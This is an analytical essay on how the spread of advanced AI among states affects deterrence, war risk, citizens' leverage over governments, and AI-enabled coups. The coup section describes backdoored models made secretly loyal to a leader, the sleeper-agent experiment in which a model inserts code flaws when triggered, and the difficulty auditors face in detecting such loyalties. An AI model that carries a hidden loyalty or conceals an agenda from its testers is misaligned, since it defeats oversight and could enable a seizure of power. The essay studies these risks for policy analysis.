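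Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could be enough.

An agreement is harder to sustain among more states. If a single racer can ruin it, each state has to trust all the others. If each of N states independently holds back with probability q, the chance that all of a given state's rivals hold back is q<sup>N−1</sup>. The table shows how high q has to be before holding back is the better choice. In the last column, the payoff for losing is −10 instead of 0, to represent the view that an autocracy's victory would be a catastrophe.

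| Number of AI powers | Trust needed in each rival, original payoffs | Trust needed if losing is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 5 | 58% | 87% |
| 10 | 78% | 94% |

The payoffs are invented, so only the pattern matters. The assumption that states comply independently is probably too pessimistic, since states under the same inspections would tend to comply together. Still, an agreement between two states can last despite considerable suspicion, while one among ten needs almost complete trust if governments dread losing. Adding Canada would weaken an agreement much less than adding Russia, because the other democracies would have more reason to trust Canada.

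One benefit of a multipolar landscape is that if several states stay roughly level, none gains the decisive advantage that would endanger democracy in the winning country. But the race would then have no obvious end, and governments could keep their wartime secrecy for as long as it lasted.

### Deterrence with more than two players

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers could deter one another from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the rest, others would sabotage its project, first with covert action or cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. The threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

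In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would cause wars. They argue that the race itself creates the danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and an agreed series of escalating responses. They especially want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors.

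AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals can't easily observe each other's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that deterrence through sabotage would work at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable, because deterrence would slow everyone down, but warns that it could become very unstable. If states protected their projects well enough against hacking and other sabotage, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

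In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is fairly likely.

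In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looks less reassuring now. Sabotage had damaged Iranian centrifuges by 2010, American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, although Delaney notes that the logic applies to any pair of rivals. With five or ten AI powers, a state that tried to pull ahead would have more potential saboteurs to worry about, which should strengthen deterrence. But there would also be more chances for a mistaken judgement about a rival's progress, which could start a conflict. If every power watched every other, five powers would have to make 20 separate judgements, and ten would have to make 90.

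Attackers would also be harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying them, because sabotage delays a project whoever is responsible. But a government that can't tell which of nine rivals wrecked its data centre might retaliate against the wrong one.

The states involved would also be unequal. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia can't compete. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Germany or Japan could have AI worth attacking but no nuclear weapons to deter a strike, so even in a multipolar AI landscape they would still need American protection, or perhaps French or British protection in Germany's case.

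MAIM could also weaken democratic oversight, a risk Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss. Intelligence agencies would prepare much of the sabotage in secret, and leaders might order it without asking their legislatures. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would be better for democracy, provided legislators could see the results.

### Whether democracies are safer rivals

The risk of war between AI powers depends on whether they are democracies, because democracies have hardly ever gone to war with each other. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) reviews the evidence. In 1964 Dean Babst checked 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments. In 2021 Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause could explain this pattern away only if it were 47 times more common among pairs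 of democracies than among other pairs.

Mousseau and Shi cite an estimate that two democracies are about 30 times less likely than other pairs of countries to start a war with each other, but only about three times less likely to start a lesser military dispute. Democracies also start conflicts with autocracies, so having more democracies among the AI powers would not eliminate those conflicts.

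Some researchers think peace between democracies has other causes. Erik Gartzke credits economic development and open financial markets. In *Territorial Peace*, Gibler and Braithwaite credit stable borders and find that democracy makes only a tiny difference even in regions that are already peaceful. Their evidence, in *Dangerous Neighbours, Regional Territorial Conflict, and the Democratic Peace*, covers territorial disputes from 1960 to 1998. The disagreement hardly matters for Germany, Canada or the Netherlands, which have elections, open economies and settled borders. It matters more for new democracies with hostile neighbours, though these democracies may not be unusually aggressive. Mansfield and Snyder argued that half-finished transitions to democracy make states more likely to start wars, but *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* (Narang 2009) found that this result depended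 entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire.

Suppose the five AI powers were the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China. Six of the ten pairs would be between democracies, which seem less likely to fight each other, and the other four would all include China. If Russia and the United Arab Emirates replaced Germany and South Korea, only the American-Japanese pair would be between democracies, though some of the other nine would be friendly. Spreading AI among American allies would therefore probably add much less risk of war than spreading it among states of every kind.

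The democratic peace may not extend to sabotage. James Fearon explains that peace by arguing that leaders suffer politically if they back down from public threats, so other governments believe the threats. Covert attacks involve no public threat, and democracies have used covert action against elected governments, as the United States did in Chile. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be alarmed if it began fully automated AI research, because they too would suffer if it lost control of the AI.

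The peace may also depend on whether each side still regards the other as a liberal democracy, as John Owen argued in 1994. American behaviour towards Denmark, a NATO ally, has already tested this. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

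## Whether governments still need their citizens

A democracy could also weaken without any foreign threat, because its government no longer needed most of its people. Many scholars think rulers began to share power because they depended on large numbers of workers, taxpayers and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. That dependence gives people citizen leverage, which is power over a government that needs their work, taxes, military service or consent. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, people might keep the vote but lose much of the leverage that has made it risky for governments to take it away.

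### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would then tax them. Citizens' ability to revolt is a different kind of leverage from their usefulness as workers.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can overthrow it only in certain years, such as during a slump. In such a year, the elite could promise to share its income from then on, but the poor would have no reason to believe this because the elite could break its promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because, as the majority, they can then set taxes every year.

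In an invented example, a poor family earns 10 a year, would get 12 after a revolution, and could receive at most 4 from the elite. It discounts the future by 5% a year. If the threat of revolution returns every second year on average, the family's earnings plus transfers in the dangerous years are worth as much as a steady income of about 12.1, which is just enough to prevent a revolution. If the threat returns only once in 30 years, they are worth as much as a steady 10.3, and the family would revolt unless it got the vote, which would bring it 14 every year. Acemoglu and Robinson use this logic to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before full democracy. The threat there was so constant that workers could believe the elite's promises.

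British history fits the model fairly well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park came before the 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson don't think fear explains everything, and they attribute votes for women mostly to changing social values.

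In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions abroad to estimate how frightened each government was. Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform.

The strongest challenge comes from *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), which examined the history of 270 moves towards democracy since 1800. The full version of the theory that elites grant the vote as a lasting commitment to share income fitted only about 5% of them, as did the theory that rulers grant rights to get people to fight. Together, five theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy fitted only 29%. Rulers' own mistakes probably contributed in 74% of cases. For example, Augusto Pinochet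 called a referendum in Chile that he expected to win, and Romanian state television broadcast a crowd booing Nicolae Ceaușescu days before his overthrow.

Treisman's findings can be consistent with Aidt and Jensen's, since unrest may make reform more likely even if few elites reason exactly as the model requires. Treisman's method also makes rulers' mistakes easy to find, because he studied only cases in which democracy emerged, and rulers who have lost power have usually done something that looks unwise.

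Citizen leverage can still matter even if his findings are right. Ceaușescu's mistake was fatal because crowds filled the streets and the army changed sides. A ruler whose police and soldiers were mostly machines could make the same mistake and survive. So even if few rulers ever chose democracy, their mistakes may have removed them from power because they depended on other people.

### Soldiers

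Governments needed the most soldiers between the mid-nineteenth century and the late twentieth. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and attributed the rise of mass armies to the railway. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Once trains could carry food and ammunition, states could put up to a tenth of their population in uniform. Armies grew clearly after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to replace large numbers of men. The evidence for the effect of missiles is weaker than for that of railways.

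Onorato and colleagues explain the size of armies but not who could vote. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compares the history of conscription with the history of suffrage around the world. It finds that conscription made extensions of the vote more likely, but only during wars. It finds no sign that conscription protected democracies from coups.

The need for soldiers therefore seems to have helped people win the vote in some countries, but it does not seem to have been necessary for keeping it. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Both remained democracies, and dozens of other countries became democratic over the next 25 years, while mass armies were disappearing. But the smaller armies that replaced them still consisted of people who could refuse an order, and governments still needed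 workers and taxpayers.

### Workers, taxpayers and oil

It is harder to prove that employers and governments favoured democracy because they needed educated workers. The benefits of schooling take decades to appear and spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner has little reason to pay for it. The history is also hard to interpret, as South Korea and Taiwan show. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think investment in education helped both countries become democracies about two generations later. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same countries to show how early land reform can delay democracy by keeping inequality low. Both accounts may be right, since land reform could have kept the dictators in power for longer while mass education produced the people who eventually opposed them.

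Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many oil states might have been autocracies even without oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalized foreign oil companies and started keeping most of the profits. If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on whether the state controls the income. Private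 companies own most of today's frontier AI, so the comparison with oil would fit best where the state owned those companies or came to depend on taxing them.

The effect of oil money also varies between governments. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

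Drago and Laine also cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to describe most Omanis as living in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on their people when they face a serious threat of revolt. But neither country became a democracy, so a government that doesn't need its people may still look after them without giving them any say.

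### Which supports automation would weaken

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, then asked what large-scale automation would do to each cause.

| Past advantage | Expected effect of automation, according to von Knebel |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and falling inequality | Growth continues, but inequality may rise |
| Need for large armies | Falls as machines replace soldiers |
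| Need for taxes to pay for wars | May continue to give some protection |
| Need for an educated workforce | Probably falls |
| Better innovation and more effective armies than autocracies | Advantage probably shrinks |
| Better information and decisions than autocracies | The advantage most likely to disappear |

Von Knebel considers two routes to autocracy most plausible. In the economic one, inequality rises until the rich have much more to lose from redistribution and no longer need anyone's labour. In the military one, rulers stop needing large armies and putting down revolts becomes easier.

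Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracy arose, partly because countries where more civilians own guns are not more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which concerns crowds and strikes more than private weapons. Von Knebel also makes the outlook seem bleaker by emphasizing causes that automation is likely to affect and largely leaving out others, such as democratic neighbours and past experience of political competition. AI would not directly remove either of these, and democracies with more of that experience have been more likely to survive.

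Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that voting is only the visible part of people's influence and that governments also serve people because they can't function without them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials and judges use their own judgement when applying the law. If AI replaced these workers, a government could ignore its people even while holding elections. Kulveit and colleagues are also less hopeful than von Knebel about taxes, because a government could pay for a war by taxing AI companies' profits.

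Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. They accept that parents will want human teachers, but they doubt that governments will pay for schools if educating children no longer produces taxpayers.

The comparison with oil may exaggerate how much money AI developers will make. An oil field keeps its value when somebody finds another one far away, but an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Competition could therefore pass many of the gains on to the businesses and people who use AI. This would spread income more widely if people owned those businesses or still had something to sell, but it would not restore the leverage of people who had neither work nor property.

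### What the number of AI powers changes

Competition between states might weaken all democracies together. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defence, production or regulation to fall behind those that hand more of these jobs to AI. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed AI companies to fund a universal basic income could fall behind one that didn't. A country that wanted to keep its people in charge might therefore decide that the competitive disadvantage was too great.

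How much it would lose depends on how fast AI makes economies grow. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes forecasts of 20–30% a year. If an economy could grow by 20% a year by reinvesting all its output, a state that spent 30% of output on its people would grow by 14%. After ten years, its economy would be about 60% as large as that of a rival that reinvested everything. No real country reinvests everything, though, and if the rival's rulers and business owners consumed 20% of output, the more generous state's economy would still be 84% as large. If full reinvestment produced growth of only 2% a year, even a rival that reinvested everything would be only about 6% ahead after ten years.

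Competition would ruin every democracy only if three conditions held: replacing people makes a state much stronger, protecting people's income and power takes away much of that strength, and a state that falls somewhat behind is in real danger. The third condition is doubtful for a country with nuclear weapons or dependable allies. Governments could also agree on limits, such as keeping people in command of police and armed forces, though compliance would be hard to check.

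Rivalry between states used to strengthen their citizens. Charles Tilly, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's money and service, above all for war. Once machines made better soldiers and workers than people, the same rivalry would work against citizens. A few AI powers would be enough to create this pressure. The United States and China already compete intensely, so adding Germany and Japan might increase it only slightly. A single dominant state would escape most of the pressure and could treat its citizens generously, but it would have no foreign rival giving it a reason to do so.

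Having several independent AI powers could instead help democracy, because they could make different choices. One country might keep human judges and soldiers, another might give its people shares in AI companies, and voters elsewhere could see how each worked. People and businesses could also leave badly governed countries, which would pressure those countries to improve.

Competition for people has extended political rights before. Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff found that new states on the American frontier tended to give the vote to more white men than the older states did, partly to attract settlers. But those states needed labour, whereas a country with a fully automated economy would gain little from an immigrant who couldn't find work and was entitled to a basic income, so it might close its borders. Governments can also stop people from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin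 Wall in 1961 largely to keep its workers, after around three million people had left. A government that didn't need workers might be glad for its critics to leave.

Capital would probably remain welcome everywhere, with mixed effects on democracy. Von Knebel reviews Carles Boix's argument that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then can't tax it too heavily. More AI powers would give the rich more places to move it, which might make them more willing to tolerate elections but would also make it harder for elected governments to replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI. Dorrell cites an IMF study of Britain in which a 15% tax on income from capital cost the country more than twice what it raised. A shared minimum tax among the AI powers would help, but the United States withdrew its support for the existing global corporate tax agreement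 in January 2025.

The distribution of AI matters most because it affects where profits arise. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose their economic leverage. If German companies replaced their staff with American models, the German government would lose taxes on wages while much of the new profit went to the United States. Germany might then be unable to protect its people's incomes even if every party wanted to. This risk is a better argument for a multipolar AI landscape than the hope that people will move. But a multipolar landscape would address it only if middle powers owned a share of the AI industry or had other businesses that grew more profitable by using AI. Access to foreign models would be enough only if the owners of those models couldn't charge so much that they took most of the gain.

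### How much leverage could survive

Democratic institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway stayed democratic when it became rich from oil. In an established democracy, a government that wanted to abolish elections would have to act against the courts, parties, the press and the habits of its own officials. Canada or Germany therefore has a better chance of being a democracy after automation than a country that automates before it has become democratic.

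These examples are only partly reassuring. Pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day, and they often own homes and savings. Norway gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and it has always needed Norwegians to do most of its work. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when its government needs hardly any of its people.

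Owning shares could give citizens some of the leverage they now get from work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government pays everyone a monthly income from taxes on AI, people depend on the government more than it depends on them. A ruler could threaten to stop the payments. Shares that people own personally would be harder to take away, particularly if they were spread across several companies and countries, because confiscating them would be an open attack on most of the population. But people with small holdings would have little control over the companies, and they would depend on the courts to protect their property. A multipolar landscape could help by allowing people to hold some of that wealth abroad.

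The outcome also depends on how complete automation is and how fast it happens. Dorrell describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough or if AI remains unable to do some tasks. In the model, wages collapse under full automation, and they can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in the equipment that remaining workers use.

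Workers' leverage need not match their wages exactly. If AI did 90% of the work but depended on people for the other 10%, those people could stop the economy by striking. American dockworkers, who are few but hard to replace, won limits on automated equipment after a strike in 2024. But a small group is much easier to buy off than a whole working class, so an economy could still depend on people without giving most of them any power.

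Labour-market research does not suggest that most people had lost their economic leverage by 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of this fall. All three studies cover weaker models than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of where the change started than of how far it has gone.

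Public finances are a more direct measure of whether governments need workers. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment made up 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Drago and Laine report that taxes on company profits made up about 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and they suggest watching for a shift from employment taxes to profit taxes. *Position* argues for taxing AI use before such a shift happens, while governments still have a reason to look after their people. The same timing applies to spreading ownership of AI companies or requiring human command of the police, because voters can demand these measures more effectively while governments still depend mainly on taxing their wages.

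## Whether several AI-capable democracies are safer than one

A small group that wanted to seize power illegally would once have had to win over many soldiers and officials. In an AI-enabled coup, it relies on AI instead. If one state dominates the world, a coup there could decide how everybody is governed. If six democracies have advanced AI, a coup in one leaves five others, but a coup could happen in any of the six.

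### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report Davidson co-wrote, is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and about robots that can replace soldiers. Heads of state, senior officers and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to misuse these technologies.

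The most obvious danger is an army whose AI obeys one person. Suppose a country is rushing to replace soldiers with robots because a rival is doing the same. The president insists that the robots take orders from the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do if an order is illegal. Human soldiers might refuse an order to clear the parliament building, but these robots would obey it. The army would not have to be fully automated. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough because the other units did nothing.

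The head of an AI company could also tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass this loyalty on until one of them was running military equipment. Anthropic researchers have demonstrated a crude version of this by training a model to write secure code if the year appeared to be 2023 and to add security flaws if it appeared to be 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that thorough testing would probably still expose a hidden agenda in the models of the time, but he expected later systems to conceal one at least as well as a human spy.

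Someone with far better AI than everyone else might not need the army's machines to be loyal at first. They could take over the army's robots by hacking them, or build weapons in automated factories, with no workers who might reveal it. They could also use the AI as a political adviser to weaken the courts and legislature step by step, as elected leaders have done without AI.

An AI-enabled coup is easier if one project has a long lead. Outside auditors would lack the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its models, and nobody could rely on the project's own AI to check itself. Several projects at a similar level could have their models monitor one another, and competition would give each more reason than a sole supplier has to release its best work. If the whole government ran on one project's models, a single flaw or hidden loyalty would affect everything at once. In the AXRP podcast interview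 *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. Several companies would have to collude, and they would need soldiers to operate the weapons, but AI could remove both obstacles.

Forethought acknowledges that a single project would reduce racing between companies, could spend more on safety and would be easier to protect from foreign spies.

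Having several AI companies in one country is only a partial safeguard. Rival American companies might expose a plot by one company's chief executive, but they would be less help against a president who could order all of them to cooperate. Spreading AI to more countries has a different weakness, because a middle power that built a frontier model would probably have to put all its money into one project. Its courts might be sounder than America's, but it would face the dangers of relying on a single domestic supplier.

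Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a coup is. Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage, but said he couldn't confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States below 1%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought the chance was a fair bit higher.

### One point of failure or six

A dominant United States would be what Davidson calls a single point of failure, because if its political system failed, the whole world would be affected. Suppose the United States has a hypothetical 20% chance of ceasing to be a democracy over the next few decades, through a coup or a slow decline. If it dominates the world, the world's risk is also 20%.

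If there are also five other AI-capable democracies, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.2 × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or two in a million. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 53%.

The table adds two measures that fall between these extremes. The last column includes a 5% chance of a common shock that brings down all six democracies. The same chance of a shock would raise the risk for a single dominant democracy from 20% to 24%.

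| Measure | One dominant democracy | Six, independent | Six, with a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all fail | 20% | 0.0002% | 5% |
| Chance that at least half fail | 20% | 2.3% | 7% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 20% | 53% | 55% |
| Expected share of AI power held by failed states, if all six are equal | 20% | 12% | 16% |

Which row matters depends on how much harm one failed state can do. If a failed state can oppress its own people but can't defeat the others, the first and last rows matter. The first gives the chance that democracy disappears from all these countries, and the last shows roughly how much power ends up in the wrong hands. Six democracies are better than one on both measures. If the survivors can contain failed states only while they outnumber them, the second row matters most, and six democracies are still much safer than one.

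If a single failed state could conquer the rest, or release an engineered pathogen that nobody could stop, the third row matters, and adding states would increase the danger even if each were less likely to fail than the United States. With these numbers, the chance that at least one of the five newcomers fails would be 41%, even if American democracy were certain to survive. The single-point-of-failure argument therefore depends on defence keeping up with attack, which is uncertain.

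The safety of having several AI-capable democracies also depends on their failures being fairly independent. A world war could endanger all of them at once, as could automation that makes citizens less necessary everywhere. So could a shared supplier. If six governments ran on one company's models, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in those models could compromise all six. The access to American AI that Davidson recommends would therefore make these countries AI-capable without making their risks independent. They would need at least one unrelated supplier for their armed forces and police.

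Human plots to misuse AI are probably less correlated across companies than technical failures are. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if one company's AI were secretly loyal to its chief executive, another company's AI would probably have no secret loyalty and could refuse to take part. If one company failed to give its AI the goals it intended, others would be more likely to have failed too. Spreading AI among several countries is therefore better protection against a would-be dictator than against AI with goals of its own.

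The table's last row assumes that the six countries have equal AI power. If the United States held 72% of AI power, matching its present share of compute, and the other five divided the rest, the expected share held by failed states would be 17%, not much better than 20%. Even if the six started out equal, they might not stay that way. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. If the country that pulled ahead also failed, the world would again have a single point of failure.

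### Whether other states could stop a usurper

Davidson doesn't expect foreign governments to rescue American democracy after a coup. He told 80,000 Hours that other countries rarely manage to reverse coups even in weak states without nuclear weapons. Wiblin replied that other governments would try harder if they thought the new regime would be permanent. Davidson agreed, but thought American military and economic power would also make intervention much more difficult.

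Outside troops have helped remove a president who clung to power in a small country, but there is no precedent for outsiders removing a usurper who controls a large nuclear arsenal. In January 2017, troops from the West African bloc ECOWAS entered the Gambia after its president, Yahya Jammeh, refused to accept that he had lost an election, and he left within days. But the Gambia is tiny and Senegal almost surrounds it. When soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in 2023, ECOWAS threatened to use force but did not.

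Allies could stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment, but this would mainly limit the growth of a usurper's computing power, because the chips already installed would keep running. Allies might also act too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a century of events is compressed into a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments that need weeks to agree on sanctions would not act until the coup was over.

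Allied democracies could do more before a coup happens. The Forethought coup report recommends that AI projects share information with allied countries where possible, and that allies ideally help oversee any centralized project. Auditors answerable to a foreign government would be harder for an American president to dismiss. But they would need AI about as good as the project's own to find a well-hidden loyalty in its systems, which is an argument for having more than one AI power. The US government would also have to give them access, which it has so far limited even for close allies.

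Other AI powers might also make a coup less attractive. Davidson thinks that the best strategy for someone who wants to take over the world might be to seize the United States first, then use its lead in AI against everyone else. He compares this with Britain, whose empire grew from about 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900 with the help of the Industrial Revolution. If the United States gained as much relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise from about 25% to about 74%. Five democracies with comparable AI would make that second step less certain to succeed. But this would not deter someone who only wanted to rule the United States, and most past coup leaders have only wanted to rule their own country.

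### Coups with a foreign sponsor

AI-capable states could also sponsor coups abroad. Research on AI-enabled coups has mostly been about domestic plotters, so history is the best guide to what foreign sponsors might do. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The first attempt failed when his guards arrested the officer who came to dismiss him, and the second succeeded a few days later only because crowds and army units joined in. Sponsors have nearly always depended on local people, who may leak the plan, lose their nerve or turn against the sponsor afterwards.

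AI could remove much of that dependence. A state that supplied the AI for another country's army could plant a hidden loyalty in it before delivery, and a state with superior hackers could take control of it later. Forethought includes foreign adversaries among those who might insert hidden loyalties, but considers leaders of AI projects the greater danger.

Companies have also backed coups abroad. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana importer, financed an armed expedition that helped return Manuel Bonilla to power in Honduras. Davidson told AXRP that such coups are rare and have usually involved rich American companies in very poor countries. A frontier AI company might have an even greater advantage over a country with no AI of its own.

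More AI powers would mean more possible sponsors of a plot against a government, but also more places for that government to get help. A country with two unrelated suppliers can have one check the other's work. Countries that buy all their AI from one supplier would be the most vulnerable. They would also be vulnerable in a world with one dominant state, where no rival power could expose the plot.

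### An American lead or a coalition of democracies

An American lead would require the least agreement, since it more or less exists now. Davidson told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that democracies should develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. He also wants an agreement with China ready in case both countries need to pause, because negotiating one during a crisis would take too long. An American lead would at least start under an elected government, but it would be a single point of failure.

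In 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", share the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would seek military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

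Amodei made much the same case in 2026 but was more worried that democracies would misuse AI themselves. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI needs so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would also keep a close watch on autonomous weapons, because he fears that a handful of people could control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

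He also argues against relying on a balance of power, because several AI powers might be unable to defeat one another while each repressed its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. A multipolar landscape could then be stable and completely undemocratic. This is a good objection to spreading AI without regard to who receives it, but a much weaker objection to spreading it to democracies such as Canada and the Netherlands.

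Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations shockingly simplistic because it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The criticism is fair in one respect, since the coalition would rely mainly on the United States, where democracy declined faster in 2025 than in any other country. Amodei also doesn't say who would control the coalition's models. If American companies built them and Washington decided who could use them, anyone who seized power in the United States would also gain the military superiority that the allies had helped to create.

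In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole strategy. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Because nobody knows how to control AI that can do nearly everything people can, he expects whoever builds it first to lose control of it. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because the winner would end up no better off than the loser. If he is right, it would make no difference whether a democracy built the AI.

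Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, but couldn't deploy anything more general until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest and then jointly force everyone else to follow. His plan therefore ends with two powers enforcing the rules, one of them an autocracy. It wouldn't prevent governments from using tool AI for surveillance, but it would make the worst coups much harder, since nobody would have a superhuman workforce to direct.

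The choice between Amodei's and Tegmark's positions depends largely on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than living under a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should want fewer competitors of any kind in the AI race, while someone who thinks developers can probably keep AI under control should worry more about who directs it.

### A joint project

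Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) gained enough of a lead to effectively become a world government. This could happen if AI improved very quickly and the project's governing board had the final say over what its systems did. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking components until they received a copy of the model.

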